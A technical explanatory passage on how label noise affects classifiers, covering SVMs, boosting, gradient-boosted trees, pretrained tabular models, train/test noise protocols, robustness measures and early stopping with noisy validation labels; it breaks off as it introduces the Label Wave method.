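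A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. With few features, it cannot carve out a region for one wrong label, so it can only move its boundary. How far the boundary moves depends on where the wrong labels are. A linear support vector machine (SVM) maximises the margin between the classes while penalising each example by its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ỹf), where f is the classifier's output and ỹ is the example's given label, +1 or −1. The loss grows linearly with an example's distance on the wrong side of the boundary.

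Suppose a dataset has 100 examples with one feature. The 50 examples of class A are at −1, and the 50 of class B are at +1, except for a few outliers at +10. Every outlier is wrongly labelled A. With seven outliers, the linear rule with the lowest total hinge loss still puts the boundary at zero and classifies every example correctly. With eight, the lowest-loss rule predicts A for every input. Increasing the share of wrong labels from 7% to 8% therefore reduces accuracy on the true labels from 100% to 50%. This happens because each outlier adds 11 to the loss of the correct rule and nothing to the loss of the rule that always predicts A.

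An SVM can also use a kernel, which lets its boundary curve. If the kernel is narrow, the boundary can enclose a single mislabelled point, but it doesn't have to. The proof by Cannings, Fan and Samworth also covers kernel SVMs.

### AdaBoost and its weights

Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones, called base classifiers, training each to make up for the errors of those before it. AdaBoost, the best-known version, starts with equal weights on all examples. A base classifier with weighted error ε gets a vote with weight α = ½ log((1 − ε)/ε). AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each example that the classifier got wrong by exp(α), and the weights of the rest by exp(−α).

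After this update, the misclassified examples always hold half of the total weight, since ε · exp(α) and (1 − ε) · exp(−α) both equal √(ε(1 − ε)). Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the first base classifier predicts every true class correctly. Its errors are exactly the wrongly labelled examples, so each of them now weighs four times as much as a correctly labelled one. Under the new weights, this classifier has an error of 50%. The next base classifier has to have a lower error, so it must agree with some of the wrong labels.

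Dietterich measured the weights that boosting gave to training examples in a medical dataset where 560 of the 2,800 labels were wrong. The mislabelled examples' share of the total weight quickly converged to one half, and many of the individual trees did little better than guessing.

AdaBoost weights each example in proportion to exp(−m), where m = ỹF(x) is the example's margin and F is the weighted vote. The margin is negative when the vote disagrees with the recorded label. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) points out that as the margin becomes more negative, AdaBoost's penalty grows exponentially, while the penalty of LogitBoost, a variant that uses a logistic loss, grows only about linearly. At a margin of −5, the penalties are about 148 and 5. The cross-entropy loss of neural networks also grows about linearly, and its gradient with respect to any class score never exceeds 1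 in magnitude.

### Why a gentler loss doesn't rescue every booster

Switching to a gentler loss does not guarantee that boosting will tolerate wrong labels. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosters of this kind whose penalty is a convex function of the margin, such as AdaBoost and LogitBoost. They proved that for any such penalty and any noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a dataset that a weighted vote classifies perfectly, but on which the booster's accuracy falls to 50% when labels are randomly flipped at that rate. Stopping early or limiting the total size of the votes does not prevent this.

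The dataset has four examples, all labelled positive. For a small γ > 0, they are (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and two copies of (γ, −γ). The two base classifiers output the features x₁ and x₂. The rule "positive if x₁ > 0" classifies all four examples correctly.

Take γ = 0.05, LogitBoost's loss and 20% noise. The vote with the lowest expected loss is then about 1.64·x₁ + 2.60·x₂. Its outputs are:

| Example | Vote | Prediction |
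|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.64 | positive |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 0.73 | positive |
| (0.05, −0.05), two copies | −0.05 | negative |

A large weight on x₁ would give all four examples a clearly positive vote. But (1, 0) has a wrong label 20% of the time, and a large weight would add a large loss each time, so the weight stays small. The other three examples then have votes close to zero. Raising the weight on x₂ reduces the loss on (0.05, 0.25) by more than it increases the loss on the two copies of (0.05, −0.05), so the booster raises it and misclassifies both copies, half of the four examples, even though the noise is class-preserving.

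Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the failure to the linear form of the vote rather than to the loss or the boosting procedure. They proved that a booster with the same kind of loss learns the best possible rule on these data at any noise rate if it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers instead. In the example, a tree succeeds because it can give each of the three distinct inputs its own output, and at each input 80% of the labels are positive. Their analysis assumes that the training data include every possible input, so it does not show how well boosted trees do on new ones. Long and Servedio noted that some boosters outside the class they studied, which build a branching structure, tolerate random noise.

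The theorem shows that no convex loss protects linear votes from wrong labels on every dataset, but neither result shows how often real datasets resemble the bad case.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the gradient of the loss, which for classification is usually cross-entropy. Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, studied a popular version, XGBoost, on four tabular datasets of 569 to 581,012 examples. They corrupted 0% to 60% of the training labels with either symmetric noise or pair noise, in which all corrupted examples of a class get the same wrong label, and measured accuracy on clean test labels.

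The model learned in a similar order to neural networks. On Dry Bean, a dataset of seven bean varieties, it at first predicted the true class for most of the mislabelled training examples at 10% noise. After about 60 rounds with pair noise and 95 with symmetric noise, it was predicting the wrong recorded label as often as the true class. At 30% noise, accuracy on the clean test set began about 30 percentage points above accuracy on the noisy training set, as expected from a model that has learned the true classes. Without early stopping, training accuracy then rose while test accuracy fell, and test accuracy fell much faster with pair noise.

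Pair noise probably does damage quickly because it gives every mislabelled example in a class the same wrong label. With seven classes and 30% noise, symmetric noise leaves 70% of the labels in each class correct and gives 5% to each wrong label. Pair noise gives the full 30% to one wrong label, so in a small group of examples that label often outnumbers the correct one by chance.

Eisenbürger and colleagues conclude that early stopping is important for these models. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences in results between settings mean little. Removing or relabelling suspect examples lowered accuracy on Covertype, their largest dataset, from 76.9% to between 72.6% and 74.6%. Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, likewise report that how much noise filters help depends on the dataset.

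### Two rankings that disagree

Two often-cited comparisons rank different classical classifiers as the most robust to noise. Nettleton, Orriols-Puig and Fornells (2010), in *A study of the effect of different types of noise*, compared four classifiers on 13 two-class datasets and found naive Bayes the most robust and the SVM the least. Hasan and Chu (2022), in *Noise in Datasets*, compared five on ten datasets and ranked random forests first, naive Bayes second, the SVM third, C4.5 fourth and nearest neighbours last. Both studies tested on clean labels when they added label noise to the training set. They also used the same software with nearly the same settings, including k = 1 for nearest neighbours and a linear SVM.

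| Classifier | Nettleton and colleagues: accuracy at 0% / 10% / 50% noise | Hasan and Chu: average score at 10% / 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 90.1 / 86.9 / 68.2 | 0.79 / 0.50 |
| C4.5 | 89.3 / 89.1 / 54.0 | 0.74 / 0.46 |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 90.8 / 86.2 / 60.5 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
| Linear SVM | 87.2 / 86.6 / 39.4 | 0.76 / 0.49 |
| Random forest | not tested | 0.81 / 0.51 |

The kind of noise probably explains most of the disagreement about the SVM. Nettleton and colleagues flipped labels only in the larger class. At their 50% setting, half of that class has the wrong label, so the smaller class becomes the larger one in the recorded labels of every dataset. Always predicting the truly smaller class would score about 30% on average, not far below the SVM's 39.4%. The SVM came last on all 13 datasets at 50% noise, but at 10% it had the best average rank of the four classifiers,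 although the differences were not statistically significant. Hasan and Chu flipped labels in all classes, which doesn't favour one class like this.

One-sided noise also makes the nearest-neighbour classifier look better than it is. The classifier copies wrong labels for about half of the larger class but still gets the smaller class right, so it would score about 65% if the classes were well separated.

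Nettleton and colleagues report accuracy, whereas Hasan and Chu mostly use AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random member of a class higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier outputs a class with no graded score, which tends to lower its AUROC.

Hasan and Chu also rank the classifiers by their scores under noise, which depend on both robustness and how good each classifier was to begin with. SCI2S separates the two, defining robustness as a small drop in performance relative to training on clean data. Between 10% and 50% noise, the nearest-neighbour classifier's score fell by 0.25, the least of the five. The random forest's fell by 0.30, the most, but it still ranked first because it started higher. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) also found that the random forest was the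 most accurate of the classic models on clean labels, but it lost accuracy almost linearly as flips increased and was less robust than an SVM. Gradient boosting held up well.

Both studies used k = 1, the worst choice under label noise, so their rankings are weak evidence about nearest neighbours in general. Neither study tuned its classifiers for noise.

### Pretrained models for tables

Recent studies also compare TabPFN and TabICLv2, which are neural networks pretrained on many artificial tables. To classify new rows, they take the labelled training rows as input and predict without changing their weights. They therefore cannot memorize wrong labels through gradient descent, but their predictions still depend on those labels.

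Results so far favour in-context tabular models such as TabPFN. *TabPFN* reports simulations in which the model did only slightly worse with noisy training labels than with clean ones, while linear discriminant analysis showed no robustness in one of the two settings. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports no drop in TabPFN's AUROC with up to 35% of the labels flipped in a two-class task. The task had only two informative features, so it was probably easy.

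Tests on real data gave similar results. *TabICLv2* (2026) replaced up to half of the training labels with random ones on six two-class datasets, and its model's performance tended to drop less than that of tree-based methods. The researchers chose datasets on which the best models were already nearly perfect, so the result may not hold for tables where the classes overlap. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) gave TabPFN and several classical classifiers the outputs of pretrained image, text and audio networks, with 10% or 20% symmetric noise in the training labels only. TabPFN's share of wins rose with the noise rate.

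## Choosing which data are noisy: the four train and test protocols

An experimenter can add noise to the training set, the test set, both or neither, which gives four protocols. Each protocol's name gives the condition of the training set first and the test set second, so in noisy-train/clean-test the classifier learns from corrupted data and is tested on clean data. Eisenbürger and colleagues corrupted only their training labels, whereas Dietterich's test labels were noisy too, so the accuracies they report measure different things.

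| Protocol | What it measures with input noise | What it measures with label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-train/clean-test | The baseline | The baseline |
| Noisy-train/clean-test | How well a classifier that learned from poor records handles good ones | How much wrong labels damage learning |
| Clean-train/noisy-test | How well a classifier that learned from good records handles poor ones | The baseline classifier, marked with a faulty answer key |
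| Noisy-train/noisy-test | Performance when old records and new cases are equally poor | The damage to learning, marked with a faulty answer key |

### What each protocol is for

The clean-train/clean-test protocol gives the baseline accuracy. "Clean" usually means only that the experimenter added no noise. Sáez Muñoz (2014), in *Estudios para clasificación con datos con ruido*, a doctoral thesis on classification with noisy data, calls such datasets noise-free but warns that they may contain an unknown number of errors. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class dataset are already wrong and the experimenter flips a random 20% of the training labels. The training noise rate is 23% (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23), and 5% of the supposedly clean test labels are wrong.

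Noisy-train/clean-test isolates the effect of noise on learning. Sáez Muñoz chose it because the test data stay the same at every noise level, so any change in accuracy comes from the training data. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (2011) defines a method as noise-tolerant if the classifiers it learns from clean and from noisy data are equally accurate on clean data. Noisy-train/clean-test is the right protocol for label noise in almost every case. For input noise, it suits a project whose old records came from a poor instrument and whose new cases will come from a good one.

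Clean-train/noisy-test suits a classifier trained on carefully checked measurements but used in a hospital or factory where the measurements are worse. Noisy-train/noisy-test suits a system that will keep using the faulty sensors that produced its training data. With label noise, practitioners end up with this protocol when all their labels come from one unreliable source and they hold some back for testing.

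### Why noisy test inputs and noisy test labels differ

A classifier in use receives inputs but no labels. If those inputs will be noisy, a test on clean inputs overstates how well the classifier will do. The best rule for noisy inputs may also differ from the best rule for clean ones. Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) found that at high noise levels, a correct tree built from clean data did worse on corrupted inputs than an imperfect tree built from equally corrupted data.

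Noisy test labels don't reflect any difficulty in the task. If a clerk records the wrong diagnosis, a classifier that predicts the patient's actual illness is scored as wrong. The exception is when the goal is to predict the record itself, such as which complaints a moderation team will uphold, because the recorded label is then the correct answer.

KEEL, a public collection of datasets and data-mining software, makes the same distinction. Its *Attribute Noise data sets* come in three versions, with noise in the inputs of the training set, the test set or both. Its *Class Noise data sets* have label noise only in the training set.

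### Two idealized classifiers

Example 1 compares two idealized classifiers on ten classes with 40% symmetric noise to show how much noisy test labels can distort a score. The perfect classifier always predicts the true class. The label-copying classifier reproduces the noisy label distribution on new inputs. For a cat, it predicts "cat" 60% of the time and each of the nine wrong classes 4.4% of the time.

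| Classifier | Accuracy on clean test labels | Accuracy on noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 60% |
| Label-copying | 60% | 37.8% |

The 37.8% comes from a formula that Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) derived in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*. For an input of true class i, the classifier predicts class j with probability Tᵢⱼ, and the dataset also records class j with probability Tᵢⱼ. If the two are independent, they agree on class j with probability Tᵢⱼ². Adding up over all classes gives the noisy accuracy for class i:

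P(prediction = recorded label) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ².

Under symmetric noise, this becomes a quadratic function of the noise rate:

(1 − η)² + η²/(K − 1).

In Example 1 it equals 0.6² + 0.4²/9 ≈ 0.378. If all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label, the formula becomes (1 − η)² + η², which gives 0.52 at the same noise rate.

The table also gives the results of all four protocols for one learning algorithm that copies whatever label distribution it learns from. It produces the perfect classifier when trained on clean labels and the label-copying classifier when trained on noisy ones. Clean-train/noisy-test and noisy-train/clean-test therefore both give 60% accuracy, although the classifier labels every input correctly in the first and misclassifies 40% of inputs in the second.

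In Example 1, noisy test labels shrink the gap between the two classifiers from 40 points to about 22. In Example 2, the dataset labels 40% of class A as B. The perfect classifier scores 100% on clean labels and 80% on noisy ones, and the label-copying classifier scores 80% and 76%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4. With 1,000 test examples, chance commonly moves each noisy score by a point or more, so an experimenter could easily misjudge a gap of 4 points. For symmetric noise, a classifier's error on noisy labels is a linear function of its error on clean labels.

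### How closely real networks follow the formula

Chen and colleagues assumed a network with enough capacity to memorize its labels. They added label noise to CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer network on half of the noisy data and tested it on the other half. The network's test accuracy followed the quadratic curve but fell slightly below it at some noise rates, which they expected because the network would make some mistakes even without noise. At 70% symmetric noise, the fraction of images from each true class that the network assigned to each class closely matched the transition matrix.

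Networks that memorize less do better than the formula predicts. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of ten units, on artificial data with up to ten classes and scored it against both noisy and clean test labels. Under symmetric noise, noisy accuracy fell steadily as the noise rate rose, but clean accuracy stayed high until the rate neared the point where the noise stops being class-preserving. An experimenter with only the noisy scores would have wrongly concluded that the network was getting steadily worse.

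Oyen and colleagues also derive a more general version of the quadratic formula that allows for overlapping classes. It gives the noisy accuracy of a classifier that picks its answer at random according to the noisy class probabilities, because their derivation replaces the classifier's choice with those probabilities. They mistakenly present it as the noisy accuracy of the Bayes classifier, which in Example 1 always gives the true class and scores 60% on noisy labels, not 37.8%.

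The same distinction matters when researchers use the formula in reverse to estimate an unknown noise rate from accuracy on held-out noisy labels, as Chen and colleagues do. If the true noise rate is 40% and the network copies the label distribution, its noisy accuracy is 37.8% and the formula gives the correct rate. If the network instead resists the noise and predicts every true class, its noisy accuracy is 60% and the formula gives an estimate of about 23%, which is too low.

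The meaning of "test accuracy" also varies, sometimes within one paper. Chen and colleagues define it in their theory as agreement with the recorded label, but they report accuracy on a clean test set when they compare training methods. *TrustNet* (2020), which extends their analysis to other patterns of label noise, also defines it as agreement with the recorded label.

### Corrupting a copy and splitting it identically

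The data-mining group SCI2S describes a procedure that keeps the protocols comparable:

1. Make a copy of the full dataset and add noise to the copy.
2. Split the original and the copy into the same folds, or parts, so that each fold holds the same examples in both.
3. Train on all folds but one, taken from the noisy copy, and test on the remaining fold, taken from the original. Repeat until every fold has served as the test fold, then average the scores.

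One original dataset and one noisy copy are enough to run all four protocols. Suppose the 1,000 examples of Example 1 are split into five folds, and the noisy copy has 400 wrong labels. In each round, the classifier trains on 800 examples from the copy, about 320 of them mislabelled, and is tested on the other 200 with their original labels (noisy-train/clean-test). Training on the same 800 examples from the original gives the baseline (clean-train/clean-test). For input noise, the experimenter can also test on the copy's version of the 200 examples, after training on either the copy (noisy-train/noisy-test) or the original (clean-train/noisy-test).

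Sáez Muñoz used five folds instead of the more common ten because larger test folds show small effects of noise more clearly. The folds were stratified, so each kept the dataset's class proportions. He repeated the split five times, so each result is an average of 25 runs. The 40 original datasets and their 1,600 noisy versions (four ways of adding noise, each at ten levels from 5% to 50%) required 41,000 training runs for each learning algorithm.

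This procedure needs a clean original, so it works only for noise that the experimenter adds. If the labels were noisy from the start, someone has to check the labels of a separate test set. Chen and colleagues trained on the unreliable labels of WebVision, a collection of web images, and tested on images that people had annotated.

### Mistakes that break the comparison

The most damaging mistake is leakage, in which test examples also appear in the training set. If the experimenter splits the original data and the noisy copy into five folds separately, about 80% of the test examples will also be in the training set, with the same features and possibly a wrong label. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier would find each of these examples at distance zero and return its recorded label, which at 10% label noise is right 90% of the time, however hard the task is.

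Adding fresh noise to the test data doesn't remove this problem. Quinlan corrupted all 551 objects in his dataset, built a tree from them, then corrupted the same 551 objects again and used them as the test set. The fresh noise kept the tree from scoring higher by memorizing particular errors, but he still tested it on objects it had learned from. In the fold procedure, the test fold contains different examples with their own errors, so memorizing the training examples or their errors doesn't help.

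Leakage can also happen during data cleaning. Running a noise filter on the whole dataset before splitting it may delete difficult examples from the test folds, which makes every classifier look better. To avoid this, the experimenter should filter only the training folds.

Random replacement can leave the actual noise rate below the stated one because, according to KEEL, a random draw sometimes restores a feature's original value. If a feature has two equally likely values, half of the replacements change nothing, so a stated rate of 20% means that 10% of the values are wrong. Quinlan defended random replacement with the example of a two-valued feature at 100% noise. Always substituting the wrong value would invert the feature but lose no information, whereas random draws would destroy it all. Either method is usable if the experimenter reports the fraction of values that actually changed.

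Labels have an equivalent problem when symmetric noise redraws them from all the classes, and this can change what a benchmark measures. *DivideMix* (2020), which introduced a widely used training method, tests at a stated 90% noise, but in its main experiments a redrawn label can be the true one. On CIFAR-10, this makes 81% of the labels wrong, and the correct label, at 19%, is about twice as common as any wrong one. If 90% were actually wrong, the correct label would be no more common than any other, so the noise would no longer be class-preserving.

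A stated noise rate may also apply to only one class. At its 20% level, KEEL relabels 20% of the largest class as the second-largest, so in its iris dataset, which has three equal classes, only about 6.7% of all labels are wrong.

Even an accurate noise rate is of little use without the pattern of errors. Oyen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 60% label noise using MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Accuracy on clean test data was 76% when each class's errors were spread over five other classes, but 12% when they all went to one other class and so outnumbered the correct labels.

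### What a robustness ratio hides

Researchers often compress the results into one number that expresses how well a classifier withstands noise. Let A₀ be its percentage accuracy without added noise and Aₓ its accuracy at noise level x%. The Relative Loss of Accuracy is the share of its original accuracy that it loses:

RLA = (A₀ − Aₓ)/A₀.

Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, propose the Equalized Loss of Accuracy instead, which divides the error under noise by the original accuracy:

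ELA = (100 − Aₓ)/A₀.

Lower is better for both, but they can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders:

| Classifier | A₀ | Aₓ | RLA | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 80% | 15.8% | 0.21 |
| Q | 70% | 68% | 2.9% | 0.46 |

RLA favours Q because Q loses little accuracy under noise. ELA favours P, which is 12 points more accurate under noise. ELA = RLA + (100 − A₀)/A₀, where the added term penalises low accuracy without noise. This term is 0.05 for P and 0.43 for Q.

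RLA does not show how accurate a classifier was before noise was added. As Sáez and colleagues point out, a classifier that guesses at random between two equally common classes scores 50% at every noise level, so it has a perfect RLA of zero but an ELA of 1. RLA can be negative if a weak classifier happens to improve when noise is added.

They compared the two measures on 32 datasets with 10% label noise, using C4.5 decision trees and an SVM. On the *vehicle* dataset, the SVM's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 74.8% and C4.5's from 71.0% to 68.9%. RLA favoured C4.5, although the SVM was nearly six points more accurate under noise. RLA favoured the classifier with the lower accuracy under noise on 13 of the 32 datasets. ELA favoured the more accurate one on all 32, so it led to the same choice of classifier as Aₓ alone.

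ELA can still mislead, because it improves with clean accuracy that the user will never get. A classifier that falls from 95% to 78% under noise has an ELA of 0.232, and one that falls from 85% to 80% has an ELA of 0.235. The first gets the slightly better (lower) score, even though the second is more accurate under noise.

An older measure, (Eₓ − E)/E, avoids the arbitrary starting point by comparing the classifier's error under noise, Eₓ, with the Bayes error, E. But nobody knows E for a real dataset, and the ratio is undefined when the classes don't overlap, because E is then zero.

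Ratios based on accuracy also understate changes when accuracy is near 100%. A fall from 99% to 98% and a fall from 60% to 59.4% both give an RLA of about 1%, but the first doubles the number of mistakes.

Finally, every ratio depends on the train and test protocol. In Example 1, the perfect classifier scores 100% on clean test labels and 60% on noisy ones, so an experimenter who corrupts the test labels along with the training labels would calculate an RLA of 40% for it. A table of A₀ and Aₓ at each noise level, with the protocol stated, lets readers see the accuracies and calculate either ratio.

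## Scoring, stopping and tuning with noisy held-out labels

Practitioners without clean labels use held-out noisy ones to compare classifiers, decide when to stop training, or choose settings such as the depth of a decision tree. These decisions depend on how the candidates rank, not on their exact scores, so a score that is 40 points too low can still lead to the right choice, depending on the pattern of the noise.

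### From clean error to noisy error

Let R be a classifier's error on clean labels and R̃ its error on noisy ones. Under symmetric noise with rate η and K classes, a prediction can disagree with the recorded label in two ways:

- The prediction is right but the recorded label is wrong. This has probability (1 − R)·η.
- The prediction is wrong and the recorded label is some class other than the predicted one. The recorded label lands on any particular wrong class with probability η/(K − 1), so this has probability R·(1 − η/(K − 1)).

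Adding the two gives the noisy error:

R̃ = (1 − R)·η + R·(1 − η/(K − 1)) = R·(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) + η.

When symmetric noise is class-preserving, the factor in brackets is positive, so a lower clean error always means a lower noisy error. In Example 1 (ten classes, 40% symmetric noise) the factor is 0.556. Clean errors of 10% and 20% become noisy errors of 45.6% and 51.1%, so the order stays the same but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6. Toner and Storkey checked the formula on a network trained on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise, and the network's clean and noisy accuracies after each epoch fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

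Solving the formula for R gives an estimate of the clean error, but the estimate is sensitive to the noise rate. If the noisy error is 45.6% and the true noise rate is 40%, assuming a rate of 38% gives an estimated clean error of 13.1% instead of 10%. The mistake shifts every classifier's estimate in the same direction and doesn't change their ranking.

### How much larger the test set must be

A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. Suppose the two classifiers above make their mistakes independently, and an experimenter wants the gap to be twice its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation. This takes about 100 test examples with clean labels. With the noisy labels of Example 1, it takes about 215 if both classifiers use the same test set, and about 645 for each if they use separate ones. Sharing the test set helps because a mislabelled example usually counts against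 both classifiers, so much of the noise cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other.

For two classifiers of nearly equal accuracy on a shared test set, the increase follows a simple formula. Only the examples on which exactly one of them is right matter much. A clean label always credits the one that is right. A noisy label credits it with probability 1 − η, credits the other with probability η/(K − 1), and otherwise credits neither. The average lead therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − ηK/(K − 1), and the required number of examples grows by a factor of about

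(1 − η + η/(K − 1)) / (1 − ηK/(K − 1))².

With ten classes:

| Noise rate | Test examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times |
| 40% | 2.1 times |
| 60% | 4.2 times |
| 80% | 23 times |

At moderate noise rates, then, a practitioner can make up for symmetric noise in the test labels simply by collecting more of them.

### When the ranking flips

More data doesn't help if the noise is asymmetric. In Example 2, where the dataset labels 40% of class A as B and never mislabels B, the less accurate of these two classifiers gets the higher noisy score:

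| Classifier | Right on A | Right on B | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| 2 | 70% | 100% | 85% | 77% |

To see why, let a and b be the shares of A and B that a classifier gets right. For a member of A, the answer "A" matches the recorded label 60% of the time and the answer "B" matches it 40% of the time, so the noisy accuracy on A is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a. On B it is b. With classes of equal size,

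noisy accuracy = 0.2 + 0.1a + 0.5b.

Clean accuracy, 0.5a + 0.5b, weights the two classes equally, but the noisy score gives class B five times as much weight as class A, so it favours classifiers that lean toward B. A larger test set would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

A practitioner who knows the transition matrix and the class sizes can correct for this, though a wrong matrix gives wrong estimates. In Example 2, every example recorded as A really belongs to A, so the share of them that a classifier assigns to A estimates a directly. Two sevenths of the examples recorded as B belong to A, so the classifier's agreement with those labels is (5/7)·b + (2/7)·(1 − a). For classifier 1 the two figures are 90% and 67.1%, which give a = b = 90%.

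Noise that is symmetric at every input can also flip a ranking if its rate varies from one input to another. Toner and Storkey prove that the formula for the noisy error then gains an extra term,

K/(K − 1) · Cov(g(x), η(x)),

where g(x) is the probability that the classifier's answer for input x is correct and η(x) is the noise rate there. The covariance is negative for a classifier that does best where the labels are most reliable, which makes its noisy error look better than the simple formula predicts.

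Suppose half of a two-class dataset is sharp photographs with perfect labels, and the other half is blurred photographs, 40% of which are labeled wrongly. Classifier 3 is right on all of the sharp photographs and 80% of the blurred ones. Classifier 4 is right on 94% of the sharp photographs and 90% of the blurred ones. Classifier 4 has a lower clean error than Classifier 3 (8% versus 10%) but a higher noisy error (24% versus 22%). Human label noise tends to vary with the input like this.

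### Five facts about choosing by noisy score

Toner and Storkey asked when the candidate with the lowest noisy error is also the candidate with the lowest clean error. They summarize their answer in five facts:

1. The two always coincide if the noise is symmetric, class-preserving and equally common at every input.
2. No other kind of noise guarantees this for every dataset and every set of candidates.
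3. If the noise is class-preserving and the candidates include a Bayes classifier, that classifier has the lowest noisy error.
4. If the noise is symmetric but its rate varies with the input, the two coincide when the candidates' accuracy is uncorrelated with the noise rate.
5. If the noise is asymmetric but follows the same matrix at every input, there is a limit to how much clean accuracy the noisy choice can cost.

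The proof of Fact 2 considers a single input and lets its class probabilities take any values. Noise preserves the order of those probabilities in every case only if it gives every wrong label the same probability. Fact 3 has limited practical use because training rarely produces a Bayes classifier.

The limit in Fact 5 is loose. It assumes that the classes don't overlap and that every column of the matrix contains the same numbers in a different order. If R̃ is the lowest noisy error among the candidates, and η_max and η_min are the highest and lowest probabilities of any particular wrong label, the loss of clean accuracy is at most

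(R̃ − η) · [1/(1 − η − η_max) − 1/(1 − η − η_min)].

With 40% pair noise and a best noisy accuracy of 50%, choosing by noisy accuracy could in principle give a model whose clean accuracy is up to 33 points below the best candidate's.

### Stopping on noisy validation accuracy

Early stopping works because networks usually learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels, but it requires choosing when to stop. Song, Kim and colleagues used two methods to choose the stopping point in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2020). One stops when error on a small clean validation set is lowest. The other needs only the noise rate and stops when training error falls to that rate. The second method did worse because networks start to fit some wrong labels before they have fitted all the correct ones.

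Toner and Storkey tested noisy early stopping, which monitors accuracy on held-out data with the same noise as the training data. It needs neither clean labels nor the noise rate. They used ten noisy datasets: four standard image collections with symmetric noise, the same four with asymmetric noise, and two with noise that depended on the input. After adding noise to the training and validation sets, they trained networks with cross-entropy and five losses meant to tolerate noise. They stopped training once validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs, restored the weights from the best epoch, and evaluated the networks on a clean test set.

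Their theory gave little reason to expect early stopping on a noisy validation set to work except under symmetric noise. Yet it matched early stopping on a clean validation set in 93% of the 60 settings, and it beat training for a fixed 100 to 150 epochs in 75%. On MNIST with symmetric noise, cross-entropy training reached 88.4% accuracy with noisy early stopping, 88.3% with clean early stopping and 34.2% without early stopping.

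The 93% depends on a lenient definition of a match. Toner and Storkey ran each setting three times and counted a match whenever noisy stopping did better or the two methods' ranges, taken as the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, overlapped. In one setting on the handwritten-character dataset EMNIST, noisy stopping averaged 53.9% and clean stopping 75.1%. This counted as a match because the noisy runs had a standard deviation of 27.9 points. Most of the other differences were small, so the general finding holds, but a practitioner who trains only once could get a much worse result with noisy stopping.

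With all six losses, fixed-length training also beat both kinds of early stopping on one dataset, CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise. In this dataset, 40% of the labels in five classes were wrong (some cats were labelled as dogs and some dogs as cats, for example), so about 20% of all labels were wrong. The margin was small with cross-entropy, where fixed-length training scored 84.5% and both kinds of stopping scored 83.6%. It was large with one of the noise-tolerant losses, where fixed-length training scored 84.8%, noisy stopping 74.9% and clean stopping 76.9%.

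Noisy validation labels can't be the main cause, since clean validation labels did little better. A more likely explanation is that training stopped too soon. If the runs stopped using clean labels had continued to the end, the epoch chosen on the validation set would probably have been at least about as good as the last one. Toner and Storkey themselves warn that stopping with a short patience (the number of epochs to wait for an improvement) can miss a second rise in accuracy.

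Stopping on noisy labels also fails when noise is not class-preserving. In an asymmetric version of MNIST, some digits received each of two wrong labels with probability η and kept their correct label with probability 1 − 2η. Above η = 1/3, the noise is no longer class-preserving because each wrong label is more common than the correct one. Stopping on noisy labels and stopping on clean labels performed almost identically below that rate, and their performance diverged immediately above it.

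### Why it works for networks and not for trees

Choosing a decision tree's depth by noisy accuracy can give much lower clean accuracy than another depth would. Toner and Storkey generated 2,000 examples in three classes, changed about 42% of the labels to the next class, and fitted trees of increasing depth. The depth with the best noisy validation accuracy had a clean accuracy 18 percentage points below that of the best depth. When they trained a neural network on the same data, its noisy and clean accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch.

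They explain that noisy accuracy depends on which wrong answers a classifier gives, as well as how many. Suppose every input has a 60% chance of being given the correct label, and 35% and 5% chances of being given each of two wrong labels. Two classifiers are each correct on 60% of inputs. One gives the 35% label on the rest, so its noisy accuracy is 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.35 = 50%. The other gives the 5% label and scores 38%. Noisy accuracy can therefore mislead when the classifiers being compared make different kinds of mistakes.

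During a training run, the kinds of mistake may rise and fall together. Toner and Storkey prove, for classes that don't overlap, that if every kind becomes rarer until the same epoch and more common afterwards, noisy and clean accuracy both peak at that epoch. In a test on three MNIST digits with asymmetric noise, the two kinds of mistake were rarest at epochs 5 and 6, and a five-class test on CIFAR images gave a similar result. They call this a partial explanation because it doesn't show why the mistakes move together.

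Tuning with noisy held-out labels probably needs more care when the candidates may make quite different mistakes, such as trees of different depths or networks trained with different losses. Epochs of the same run are more alike, so a few hundred clean labels are probably more valuable for choosing between different models than for deciding when to stop training one of them.

### Label Wave: stopping without held-out labels

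Holding data back for validation leaves less for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this with a method called Label Wave, which monitors how often the network changes its mind about the training examples. It never compares a prediction with a label. The procedure is:

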